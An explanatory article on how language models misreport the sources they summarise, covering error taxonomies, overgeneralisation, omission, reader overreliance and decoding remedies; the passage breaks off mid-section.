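# How language models misreport the sources they summarise, and how extracting source sentences reduces the errors

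## What it means for a summary to be faithful to its source

Automatic summarisation uses software to turn one or more documents into a shorter text that keeps the most important information. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now do much of this work. Google has shown AI-written summaries above many of its search results since 2024, and hospital staff use chatbots to draft discharge letters. The summaries read well, but some contradict the original document, add to it, or leave out something the reader needed. Developers can let the model write freely and check the result, or confine it to sentences copied from the document and edit those as little as possible.

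A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. To get a summary, a user gives the model the document and an instruction such as "list the risks". The model computes a probability for each possible next token, the software selects one and appends it, and the cycle repeats until the summary is complete. The document strongly influences those probabilities, but so do patterns the model learned in training, including what documents of this kind usually contain. Nothing in the cycle compares a finished sentence with the document, although a developer can add a separate check.

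### Copying and rewriting

The passage below is from an invented model card, a document in which a developer describes an AI model. The model in this one is also invented.

- (S1) "The model was trained on English news articles."
- (S2) "It may underperform on text in other languages."
- (S3) "In our test of 200 medical summaries, 14 contained a wrong dosage."
- (S4) "It has not been evaluated on legal documents."
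- (S5) "We found no evidence that it leaks personal data from its training set."

A summary of this card's risks can be extractive or abstractive. An extractive summary copies sentences or spans from the source, meaning the document or documents being summarised. Here it might consist of S2, S3 and S4. An abstractive summary rewords the content, for example as "The model is weaker outside English and makes some dosage errors." In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey of the field, Alansari and Luqman (2025) call abstractive summaries more prone to error, because each paraphrase can change the meaning.

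In practice, summaries fall on a scale between the two. *FEQA* (2020), a paper on testing summaries with questions, describes a scale that runs from copying a whole sentence, through copying part of one or keeping only some of its words, to fusing several sentences into a new one. It compared the summarisers of the time and found more factual errors as the wording moved further from the source. Extractive summaries were largely faithful because they copied. A copied sentence can still mislead without the sentences around it. For example, a reader who sees only S4 cannot tell what "it" is.

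### Faithful and factual

A summary is faithful if the source supports everything in it, even if the source is wrong. A factual summary contains only true statements, which may or may not come from the source. Summaries usually have both properties or neither, so the difference is easy to miss.

A summary is unfaithful if it adds information that is not in the source, even if that information is true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example involving a BBC article, which reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary correctly placed the contest in 2016, but the article did not give the year. The same summary also wrongly named the candidate "Zac Goldwin" and had him seeking the Labour nomination. A reader would need outside knowledge to tell the true addition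 from the false ones.

The opposite case is a correct report of a mistaken source. Suppose the developer of the imaginary model miscounted, and 24 of the 200 medical summaries had a wrong dosage. A summary that gives the number as 14 is then faithful but false, and comparing it with the card could not reveal the mistake. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) therefore assess only whether the source supports the statement, and leave the quality of the source to a separate assessment.

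A summary can be true without being faithful to its source. Maynez and colleagues had annotators examine 500 BBC articles, each with four machine summaries and the journalist's own opening sentence. The annotators found unsupported material in 76.9% of the journalists' sentences, about as often as in the machine summaries. The journalists' additions were presumably true, since they knew things about the story that the article body left out. Most of the unfaithful machine summaries were untrue as well. For the best system, 26.9% of summaries were faithful, and counting those that were unfaithful but true raised the figure only to 34.7%. These systems are long obsolete, so their error rates are no guide to those of current systems.

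Maynez and colleagues favoured allowing true additions that improve a summary, and noted that researchers had reached no consensus. Their position makes sense for a sports report, where a writer who knows the game adds colour and context, but much less sense for a list of the risks in a document. Readers of such a list assume that the developer disclosed each risk, so an addition misinforms them about the developer even when it is true of the model. A stricter standard that excludes all additions is also more practical, because faithfulness can be checked by comparing the summary with its source, while checking truth can require experiments.

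The common word for these failures, hallucination, blurs the distinction between content that is unfaithful to the source and content that is factually wrong. Alansari and Luqman apply it to content that is inaccurate or that external evidence does not support. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, include content that is factually incorrect, self-contradictory or fabricated. Under either definition, a summary that faithfully reports the miscounted dosages could count as a hallucination. For summaries, it is more useful to limit the term to generated content that the source does not support.

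### Entailment and atomic claims

"Support" usually means entailment. One text entails another when anyone who accepts the first must accept the second. Entailment can run in only one direction. S1 entails that the developer trained the model on news articles, but that statement does not entail S1, because the articles might not have been in English. Researchers who build language software often ask only whether a person who read the first text would conclude that the second is most likely true.

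Rashkin and colleagues turn this into a test by asking whether an ordinary listener would affirm "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the statement. The test allows inference. Their example is an encyclopaedia paragraph that gives George Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968. According to that paragraph, Harrison was 25 when the album came out, although it does not state his age. By the same reasoning, a summary of the model card may say that 7% of the tested medical summaries contained a wrong dosage, since 14 out of 200 is 7%.

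It is not always clear which inferences are permitted. Rashkin and colleagues list as a hard case the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes, when the source gives the length of each film separately. The sum is right, but the listener must also know which films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the cinema versions. Careful people can disagree about how much background knowledge to assume the listener has.

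Entailment is also only a minimum requirement. Maynez and colleagues point out that a document always entails its own first sentence, so a summary of the model card that consisted only of S1 would pass an entailment test without including any warnings.

A sentence can also be partly right. S1 supports one half of "The model was trained on English news articles and legal documents", but nothing in the card supports the other half. Researchers therefore break summaries into atomic claims, the smallest statements that a reader can check separately. *FActScore* (2023), which introduced a widely used method for scoring long texts, defines the unit as "a short sentence conveying one piece of information". Under the rule that *CLATTER* (2025) gives in its instructions to models, a statement counts as supported only if the document entails every component, so it fails if the document contradicts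 or doesn't mention even one of them.

There is no agreed rule for where one piece of information ends and the next begins. *Molecular Facts* (2024) gives the example "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986", which a checker could keep whole or split into the medal, the venue and the date. It also cites a comparison in which the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9, depending on the splitting method. Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, had people and language models split German administrative documents under written guidelines. Agreement remained highly variable even after several revisions to the guidelines. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, often merged separate facts, omitted conditions or overgeneralised. Checking a summary is supposed to catch such errors, but here the models introduced them during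 splitting, which comes before checking.

Splitting statements too finely also causes problems, because it can remove details needed to check them. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example that France has 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. Shortening this to "France has a population of 64.5 million" removes the date and the exclusion. *TriQua* instead keeps a core claim with its qualifiers attached and marks each part right or wrong separately. Claims drawn from the model card need the same care. The claim from S2 should keep the word "may", and "14 contained a wrong dosage" is hard to interpret without the total of 200.

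### A flawed list of risks

Suppose that a user gives the card to a language model, asks for the risks it names, and receives this constructed list:

- (a) underperforms on non-English text
- (b) gives wrong dosages in 14% of medical summaries
- (c) fails on legal documents
- (d) leaks personal data
- (e) reinforces gender stereotypes

Every entry is wrong. Entry (a) drops "may" and so presents a possibility as a finding. Entry (b) reports a count of 14 as 14%, when 14 out of 200 is 7%. Entry (c) reports a failed test when no test was run. Entry (d) drops the negation in S5 and so reports a leak that the developer found no evidence of. Entry (e) is invented, since the card does not mention gender.

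Entries (a), (c) and (e) may well be true of the model, but they are still unfaithful to the card. "According to the card, the model fails on legal documents" is false however the model performs on those documents, because the developer reported no result either way.

One-word errors happen in real use. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 sets of comments from ten physicians on AI summaries of patient records. Most of the feedback was positive, but one summary described a patient's aortic stenosis (a narrowing of a heart valve) as "severe" when the record said "moderate", which could have led the physician to choose the wrong treatment.

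### Why readers seldom notice

People read a summary to avoid reading the source, but only someone with the source at hand can see errors of this kind. The flawed list looks normal because it is grammatical and confidently worded, and each entry is the kind of thing that model cards do warn about. Alansari and Luqman note that older language software often produced obvious nonsense when it failed, whereas modern models write fluently whether or not the content is right.

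Browsing records suggest that few people who read a summary open its sources. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 1% of visits to pages with an AI summary led to a click on a source cited in the summary. The count covered only the first three cited links, and many searchers had no reason to check, so this is weak evidence about readers with something at stake. Chatbot users check sources somewhat more often. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports that 10–28% of users in earlier studies clicked source links. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that the rates of hovering over references and clicking on them were both below 25% on every chatbot tested, while satisfaction remained high.

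In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people several tasks, including summarising a 700-word science article within 15 minutes with a chatbot's help. The researchers had planted eleven errors in the chatbot's instructions, such as a claim that sneezing flushes out "cells" where the article had "particulates". Participants who kept many of the errors tended to paste in long blocks of the chatbot's text after a quick look. One of them explained, "After a rough review, the summary content is basically consistent with the article." Those who kept few errors tended to read the article carefully first. The study shows a correlation, and the time limit may have encouraged haste, though people also ask for summaries because they are in a hurry.

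Checking an answer against its source is hard, even for people with no other task. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI system had supposedly drawn from news articles. Of these answers, 70% were correct. When participants had the full article, they took about 46 seconds per answer and judged 85.7% correctly. When they had an AI-written explanation instead, they took 25 seconds, accepted 86.5% of the answers, and missed more of the wrong ones. Lists and summaries were harder to judge than single facts.

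Professional duty only partly ensures that people check what AI writes. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used AI at least weekly to write clinical documents. These users estimated that they checked an average of 70% of the drafts line by line. Thirty-six of them had come across an error that could have affected a patient's care, and those who trusted the tools more tended to check a smaller share of the drafts.

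## The kinds of error in generated summaries

The five entries in the flawed list are wrong in different ways. A reader can see that the number in entry (b) is wrong by comparing it with the card, but entry (e) has no counterpart there. A list can also omit a risk, in which case nothing in the list gives the reader a reason to look for it. Researchers have classified such errors in several different ways.

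### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

Maynez and colleagues sorted errors by where the material came from. An intrinsic error misuses material from the source. One system, summarising the article about Zac Goldsmith's nomination, wrote of "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions Khan and the office of mayor, but it does not say that Khan ever held that office. An extrinsic error adds material that the source lacks, such as the first name "Nigel", which another system gave to Goldsmith.

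Three annotators marked the errors in each summary, and an error counted only if all three had marked at least one word in common. Extrinsic errors appeared in 63–72% of the machine summaries, and more than 90% of these errors were false as well as unsupported. Intrinsic errors appeared in 17–20% of the machine summaries, compared with 7.4% of the journalists' sentences.

One of the four systems could copy individual words from the article. It had the lowest rate of extrinsic errors (63.3%) and the highest rate of intrinsic ones (19.9%), although other systems came close on both. Copying words may make a system invent less, but the system can still combine the copied words wrongly.

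For checking a summary, it is more useful to classify errors by how the statement relates to the source than by where its content came from. An intrinsic error then distorts or contradicts the source, and an extrinsic error is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts. The two methods usually, but not always, classify an error the same way. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a news report about 500 seriously injured people, most of whom travelled to Kathmandu by road. In a model's summary, a team airlifted them there. "Airlifted" comes from outside the report, so the error is extrinsic by origin, but it contradicts the report, so it is intrinsic by its relation to the source.

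### Which part of the sentence is wrong

Developers cannot use either definition to identify what went wrong inside a sentence. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) offers a finer classification, based on the linguistic idea that a sentence describes an event or state through a predicate (usually the verb), its participants, and circumstances such as time, place and degree of certainty. Any of these can be wrong. Further categories cover content that a reader cannot check against the source and errors in the links between statements.

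The examples in the table are adapted from theirs. The source passage reports that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after a 2014 outbreak. It says that scientists had to sequence the virus's DNA before they could run trials, and that they did not expect a COVID-19 vaccine in the year the passage was written.

| Category | What is wrong | Example |
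|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The event or relation | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine in 2019. |
| Entity | A participant or its attributes | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019. |
| Circumstance | Time, place, manner or certainty | The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2014. |
| Coreference | A pronoun or other reference that points to the wrong thing or to nothing | The first Ebola vaccine won approval in 2019. They say a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely this year. |
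| Discourse link | The order or causal connection of statements | Scientists had to complete successful trials and then sequence the virus's DNA. |
| Out of article | Content that the source lacks | China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. |
| Grammar | A sentence too garbled to mean anything | The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started. |

Paid annotators applied these categories to 2,250 news summaries generated by systems of the time and found at least one error in 60% of them. The most common errors were out-of-article and entity errors in single-sentence summaries, and entity and coreference errors in summaries of about three sentences. *FRSUM* (2022) later merged the coreference, link and grammar categories because these errors were rare in generated summaries.

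Annotators agreed more often on whether a sentence contained an error than on the type of error. On average, 91% sided with the majority on whether a sentence contained an error. For the sentences that all three annotators called wrong, 74% sided with the majority on the type of error.

Extractive summaries can contain coreference errors too. When a summary copies S4 alone, its unexplained "it" counts as an error under the definition of Pagnoni and colleagues, even though every word comes from the source in its original order.

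### Conflicting or baseless, evident or subtle

Niu and colleagues added a judgement of how obvious the error is. They studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches passages from a collection and a language model answers from them. Their corpus contains nearly 18,000 responses by six models from 2023, including GPT-4. The models answered everyday questions, described restaurants and bars from structured data, and summarised news. Annotators marked the exact words that were wrong and gave each span one of four labels:

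- **Evident conflict:** the response plainly contradicts the source. The Kathmandu airlift is an example.
- **Subtle conflict:** a changed word shifts the meaning. A law against "disparaging" trademarks became a law against "disqualified" ones.
- **Evident baseless information:** the response adds a fact without support. A restaurant that offered takeout also acquired a delivery service.
- **Subtle baseless information:** the response adds an inferred detail or a common assumption. A recipe that called for onions became one that called for cooked onions.

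About 30% of the news summaries contained at least one error. Across all three tasks, baseless information was much more common than conflict. Two annotators working separately agreed on 91.8% of responses, but on only 78.8% of spans.

Niu and colleagues counted unsupported additions as errors even when they might be true, and gave those that might be true a separate tag. These make up 13.5% of all marked spans. Anyone who considers true additions acceptable can exclude the tagged spans and recompute the rates.

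Another tag marks errors caused by missing values. In the business data, some fields were "null" because nobody had recorded, for example, whether a restaurant took reservations, and models often read this as "no". The annotators labelled this error evident baseless information, and it made up 59% of GPT-4's errors on the task. The same error appears in entry (c) of the flawed list of risks, where a missing evaluation is reported as a failure.

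### The disputed middle

Some sentences are hard to classify as supported or unsupported. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986. A summary stated that he had won the Masters Tournament six times. Golf followers know that the winner receives a green jacket, so to them the article supports the statement. Other readers would have to look it up. The ordinary-listener test of Rashkin and colleagues does not settle such cases.

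Ding and colleagues therefore created a category called Out-Dependent. A sentence belongs in it if the document alone does not entail the sentence, but the document and outside knowledge together do. Knowledge of the language itself does not count as outside knowledge. Their remaining categories for factual statements are:

- **Explicitly supported:** the document entails the sentence and contains an equivalent of each event, relation or state in it.
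- **Implicitly supported:** the document entails the sentence, but the reader has to infer some part of it.
- **Contradicting:** the document entails that the sentence is false.
- **Fabricated:** the document neither entails nor contradicts the sentence, and outside knowledge does not support it either.
- **Ambiguous:** the sentence or the document has several readings, which lead to different labels.

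One article in the collection reported Turkey's claim that a Russian jet had ignored warnings to leave "its airspace". A summary changed this to "Syrian airspace". That is right if "its" refers to Syria and wrong if it refers to Turkey, so the summary's sentence counts as Ambiguous.

The resulting dataset, VeriGray, contains 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. The documents come from FaithBench, an earlier benchmark whose looser grades, "benign" and "questionable", were meant to capture such cases. Some of the summaries came with the documents, and Ding and colleagues generated the rest with GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and the small model Qwen3-8B. The models had instructions to rely solely on the passage.

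Two graduate students annotated the sentences by following a decision tree. When they selected a sentence, a tool highlighted the passages in the document most likely to be relevant. If the document was not enough to decide, they searched the web. They had to cite a reliable page for every Out-Dependent label and give evidence from the document for every unfaithful one. The annotators then reviewed each other's work. Finally, five language models judged the sentences that were neither Ambiguous nor Out-Dependent, and the annotators rechecked each sentence where any model's judgement differed from theirs. The procedure is careful, but it relies on only two annotators, who have similar training.

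Overall, the documents supported 76% of the sentences, 63% explicitly and 13% implicitly. About 14% were unfaithful, and most of these were Fabricated (11% of all sentences). Another 8% were Out-Dependent, and fewer than 1% were Ambiguous.

The share of unfaithful sentences ranged from 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to 29% for Qwen3-8B. It was about 6% for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 had the largest share of sentences in the two disputed categories combined, at 15% each. A checker who rejected every disputed sentence would therefore put GPT-5's error rate at about 21%, more than three times the rate reported by a checker who accepted them all.

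### One list under four classifications

The table applies the published definitions to the flawed list. Some of the placements are matters of judgement.

| Entry | Maynez and colleagues | Pagnoni and colleagues | Niu and colleagues | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) underperforms on non-English text | Intrinsic | Circumstance | Subtle conflict | Fabricated or Out-Dependent |
| (b) gives wrong dosages in 14% of medical summaries | Intrinsic | Entity | Evident conflict | Contradicting |
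| (c) fails on legal documents | Intrinsic | Predicate | Evident baseless | Fabricated |
| (d) leaks personal data | Intrinsic | Predicate | Evident conflict | Fabricated |
| (e) reinforces gender stereotypes | Extrinsic | Out of article | Evident baseless | Fabricated |

The classifications give the same result for the wrong number in (b), if it is read as a report of the developer's test, and for the invented risk in (e), but different results for the other three. For example, (c) is a misuse of source material by origin, because the card mentions legal documents, but an addition by logic, because an untested model might pass or fail.

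Under Ding and colleagues' strict definition, the card's statement "we found no evidence that it leaks personal data" leaves open whether (d) is true, because failing to find leaks does not prove that there are none. Most readers would still say that the two contradict each other.

The label for entry (a) depends on how much outside knowledge the checker allows. S2 says only that the model "may" underperform. A checker who knows that models trained on English text usually do worse in other languages could combine that with S1 and label the entry Out-Dependent, while one who wanted evidence about this particular model would label it Fabricated.

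All three disputed entries present a statement about the limits of the developer's knowledge as a finding. Statements about such limits are common in documents about risk, so studies that count "contradictions" and "fabrications" in summaries of these documents may get different totals for the same errors. Comparing the share of summary statements that the source supports is safer.

Some types of error are harder to detect than others. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) used the RAGTruth corpus to test a method for finding unsupported text. The method caught 76% of the evident and 83% of the subtle baseless material, but only 16% of the evident and 18% of the subtle conflicts, probably because a conflicting statement closely resembles something in the source. Such a checker would probably find the invented gender stereotypes in (e) but could easily miss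 the wrong percentage in (b).

### Overgeneralisation

None of these classifications has a separate category for overgeneralisation, in which a summary makes a claim broader or more certain than the one in the source. Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), studied it in 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models summarised 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and some of the models also summarised 100 full medical articles.

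The researchers coded a text as "generalised" if its conclusions included at least one of three features:

- **A generic:** a present-tense claim about a whole category, with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- **The present tense for a result:** "coffee does not increase" a symptom, where the study reported that it did not do so among the participants.
- **A recommendation:** "doctors should offer" a treatment, where the study reported only that patients benefited from it.

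All other conclusions counted as "restricted". Two coders classified the texts. A third, who did not know which texts came from a model, checked 100 of them and largely agreed.

One of the medical abstracts reported that dulaglutide, at two specified weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the doses, the duration and the comparison with a placebo. The sentence contains no wrong dose or date, so an annotator looking for incorrect details might accept it.

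Results for the 100 medical abstracts appear below. The accuracy prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Generalised conclusions, plain request | Generalised conclusions, accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
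| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries worse for every model tested this way except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across the models, it roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26 times). Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, which makes them keep thinking of one, but they did not test this explanation. They also tried only one wording, so a more specific instruction, such as "keep the past tense and the study population", might work better. Asking the models to work step by step made no significant difference overall.

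Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse. The four older models are Claude 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 2, and the other six were tested in March 2025. The LLaMA figures fit the conclusion well, rising from 51 to 89. OpenAI's models got worse up to ChatGPT-4o, but ChatGPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4 Turbo. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 generalised conclusions, compared with 20 in the originals, and a real difference can fall short of statistical significance with only 100 texts.

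Human experts overgeneralised less than the models. For the 100 full articles, the researchers collected summaries that specialists had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. These summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of containing a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as for the specialists' summaries. Specialists writing for doctors are a demanding comparison, though, and Peters and Chin-Yee note that press officers and marketing staff have more reason to exaggerate.

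Odds ratios such as 4.85 are easy to misread. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and for common events a ratio of odds is much larger than a ratio of chances. The study reports that LLaMA 3.3's odds of a generalised conclusion were 39 times those of the abstracts, but its table shows 89 such texts for the model and 20 for the abstracts, or about four and a half times as many. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* overstated the findings when it said that chatbots were "five times more likely" than experts to oversimplify. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* also overstated them, saying that the models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The study measured only whether the summaries were broader than the originals,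 not whether they were inaccurate.

Some generalised conclusions may not be errors. A writer who changes "did not increase" to "does not increase" may only be following ordinary English usage, and Peters and Chin-Yee accept that some generalisations are warranted and useful. Changing the tense can still affect what readers believe. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which students judged generic claims to apply more widely than past-tense ones. In the paper's own study, 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees rated 18 research conclusions in generic, past-tense and hedged forms. Laypeople rated the generic versions as more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did.

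The same study had ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rate the conclusions, and they rated the generic ones higher still. This suggests that these later models also treat broad statements as strong ones. They rated sentences rather than summarising papers, though, so the result does not show how often they overgeneralise. The percentages from the 2025 study are for models that their developers have since replaced.

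Correcting the number in (b) of the flawed list would not be enough. "Gives wrong dosages in 7% of medical summaries" has the right percentage, but it presents the result of one test as a general property of the model. The developer tested 200 summaries, and the error rate might differ for another hospital's documents. A faithful entry would read "gave wrong dosages in 14 of 200 medical summaries in the developer's test".

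Overgeneralisation often comes from leaving words out, but not every deletion widens a claim. Dropping "English" from S1 gives "The model was trained on news articles", which is vaguer than the original but follows from it. Dropping "from its training set" from S5 gives "We found no evidence that it leaks personal data". That claim is broader than the original because it also covers data that users type in, which the developer may never have examined. Removing a detail usually weakens a plain positive claim, but it strengthens a claim that begins "no evidence that", because of the negation. Removing a hedge such as "may" also strengthens a claim.

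### Omission

A summary has to leave out most of its source, but it becomes misleading when it omits something the reader needs. Rickman's *Evaluating LLM summarisation in high-risk, public-sector contexts* tests whether a model's summaries of long procedural texts, such as judges' sentencing remarks and offending histories, retain key facts, including those that bear on public safety.

Summaries by six small, inexpensive models retained 93% of the facts in shoplifting cases and 84% in terrorism cases. For terrorism, Gemini 1.5 Flash retained the most, at 94%, and Claude 3 Haiku the least, at 69%. GPT-4o mini retained 93% for shoplifting but only 72% for terrorism. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did slightly worse on terrorism cases than its predecessor, Gemini 1.5 Flash.

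These figures are provisional and depend on the method. The project counted a fact as present if the summary contained an exact match. When it instead used a numerical measure of similarity, the terrorism figure dropped to 74%. The project does not explain in its published results how it chose the facts, and a different choice could change the rates. In the accompanying text, it also misreads an odds ratio of 0.40 as meaning that terrorism summaries were "about 40% as likely" to include a given fact. Based on the percentages, they were about 91% as likely.

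An omission can mislead even when the source supports every sentence in the summary. Suppose that a summary of the model card consists of two sentences copied word for word:

- "The model was trained on English news articles."
- "We found no evidence that it leaks personal data from its training set."

Both sentences are faithful, but a doctor who read only them would not learn that 14 of 200 medical summaries contained a wrong dosage. People expect a summary to include anything serious, so when it does not mention a risk, they reasonably conclude that the source did not mention one either. The two sentences therefore falsely imply that the card contains nothing worse.

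Copying sentences therefore does not protect against omission. The classifications above also miss omissions, because their annotators label only words that appear in the summary. To find an omission, a checker has to decide which facts in the source matter and look for each one in the summary.

Which facts matter depends on the reader. A law firm choosing a model needs S4, but a hospital can ignore it and needs S3 instead. Civil Service College's *LLMs In The Public Sector* argues that even similar-looking tasks, such as summarising the meetings of two government agencies, differ quite a lot in which facts matter. Developers cannot test a summariser in advance for every purpose, so the article recommends that users check summaries against their own needs as they work, using software designed to help them.

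That check becomes harder once people routinely use the summary instead of the source. In GovInsider's *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record*, Karl Hopkins, who works in the UK public sector, describes an official who corrects a summary once or twice under pressure and then files it. The next official to handle the case relies on that summary to judge what is relevant and what is already settled.

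## Why models depart from the source, and what prompting and training change

A language model's weights, billions of numbers that stay fixed while it writes, store the patterns it learned in training. The weights influence every token of a summary, alongside the source and the text the model has already written. They also supply the grammar and vocabulary, so a developer cannot simply switch them off. In the flawed list of risks, the invented entry "reinforces gender stereotypes" most likely comes from the weights, since nothing in the model card suggests it.

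Researchers have traced unfaithful summaries to stored knowledge, training, the position of material in a long text, and requests for content that the source lacks. The evidence for these causes varies in strength. If summaries of long documents contain more errors, the cause may be the documents' length or their harder subjects. Evidence is more convincing when researchers change one thing, keep the rest the same, and see whether the errors change.

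### Stored knowledge that overrides the source

In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave Meta's model LLaMA a document saying that Argentina had won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and asked how many times the country had won. The model answered "Two". Part of its training data was out of date, and it gave the answer it had learned instead of the one in the document.

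Their remedy, context-aware decoding, leaves the weights alone and changes how the software chooses tokens. At each step the software runs the model twice, once with the document in the prompt and once without it. The run without the document shows what the model would write from stored knowledge alone. The software then favours the tokens that the document made more likely:

score = P(with document) × [P(with document) ÷ P(without document)]^α

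It rescales the scores so that they add up to 1, then picks a token in the usual way. The exponent α sets the strength of the correction, and α = 0 means no correction. Shi and colleagues set α to 0.5 for summaries and to 1 for questions where the document contradicted the model's stored knowledge.

Suppose a summary of the model card so far reads "The model was trained on English" and the next word can only be "news" or "web". Many language models learn from web pages, so "web" would be far more likely without the card. The card makes "news" more likely than it was, but "web" is still the more likely word. These probabilities are invented.

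| Next word | Without the card | With the card | Ratio | Score at α = 1 | Rescaled, α = 1 | Rescaled, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| news | 10% | 40% | 4 | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 | 80% | 62% |
| web | 90% | 60% | 0.67 | 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.4 | 20% | 38% |

Ordinary decoding would usually pick the wrong word. Context-aware decoding usually picks the right one, because the card made "news" four times as likely.

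Shi and colleagues tested the method on eight models of the time and two collections of news articles, and an automatic score for factual consistency rose in every case. For the larger LLaMA model, it rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on one collection and from 47.7 to 66.4 on the other. They also used passages in which the answer to a question had been replaced with a random name, so a faithful model would answer with the new name. LLaMA did so 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% of the time with the method.

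The gains were much smaller for FLAN-T5, the only model family tested that had been trained to follow instructions, as today's chatbots are. Its larger version improved from 73.0% to 77.1% on the altered passages but fell from 85.5% to 82.5% on the original ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to the model having seen that set of questions in training.

Newer models show the same trade-off, so earlier training on the questions is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) tested six open models with up to 14 billion weights. Context-aware decoding raised scores by 7.8 points where the passage contradicted what the models had memorised and lowered them by 2.1 points on ordinary passages. At double the strength, the loss on ordinary passages grew to 7.7 points.

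The formula can make a correct word less likely. Suppose the summary has reached "The model was trained on" and the candidates are "English" and "multilingual". Without the card, "English" has a probability of 95%. With the card, it has 90%, because S2 mentions other languages and makes "multilingual" a little more likely. At α = 1, the correction lowers the probability of "English" from 90% to 81%, even though both runs strongly favour it. Most of a model card's content also appears in other model cards, so a method that helps with surprising statements but worsens ordinary ones could do more harm than good.

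Lee and colleagues reduced the damage by comparing the full prompt with two altered versions, one with an unrelated passage and one that tells the model to ignore the passage instead of using it. The method weights each comparison separately. It gained 7.2 points on contradicting passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones. Both methods need the model's token probabilities and at least one extra run for every token, so a person typing into a chatbot cannot use them.

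The experiment also gives good evidence that stored knowledge causes errors. The six models answered the same questions from the original passages and from versions with the answer swapped, and their average score dropped from 76.0 to 56.9. The swap was meant to change only whether the passage agreed with what the models had memorised, but a swapped name can fit poorly with the rest of a passage, which may account for part of the drop. The models were also answering questions, and they may rely on memorised facts less often when summarising.

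### Training that rewards additions

Models can learn to add material by imitating the summaries used to train them. About three quarters of the journalists' summary sentences that Maynez and colleagues examined contained material missing from the article. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier experiments that tested this explanation by changing how models were trained, and the results support it. Longer training on noisy examples made summaries less consistent with their sources, and leaving unsupported words out of the training calculation made them more consistent.

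The evidence that human preferences contribute to these errors is weaker. Developers also tune models on people's ratings of their answers, and a rater who does not check the source may well prefer the fuller summary. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) found in *TrueBrief* that longer summaries tended to be less faithful, so a preference for fuller summaries could encourage errors. But this is a correlation, and they did not test whether changing the raters' preferences affected the errors.

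Whatever the origin of the habit, further training can weaken it. Huang and colleagues had four small models summarise news articles and chat conversations, and used GPT-4o to mark the exact words that the source did not support. This produced nearly 112,000 training examples. Even the errors of a weak model usually occupy only part of a summary, so punishing the whole summary would also punish words that were right. The researchers compared three ways of using the marks:

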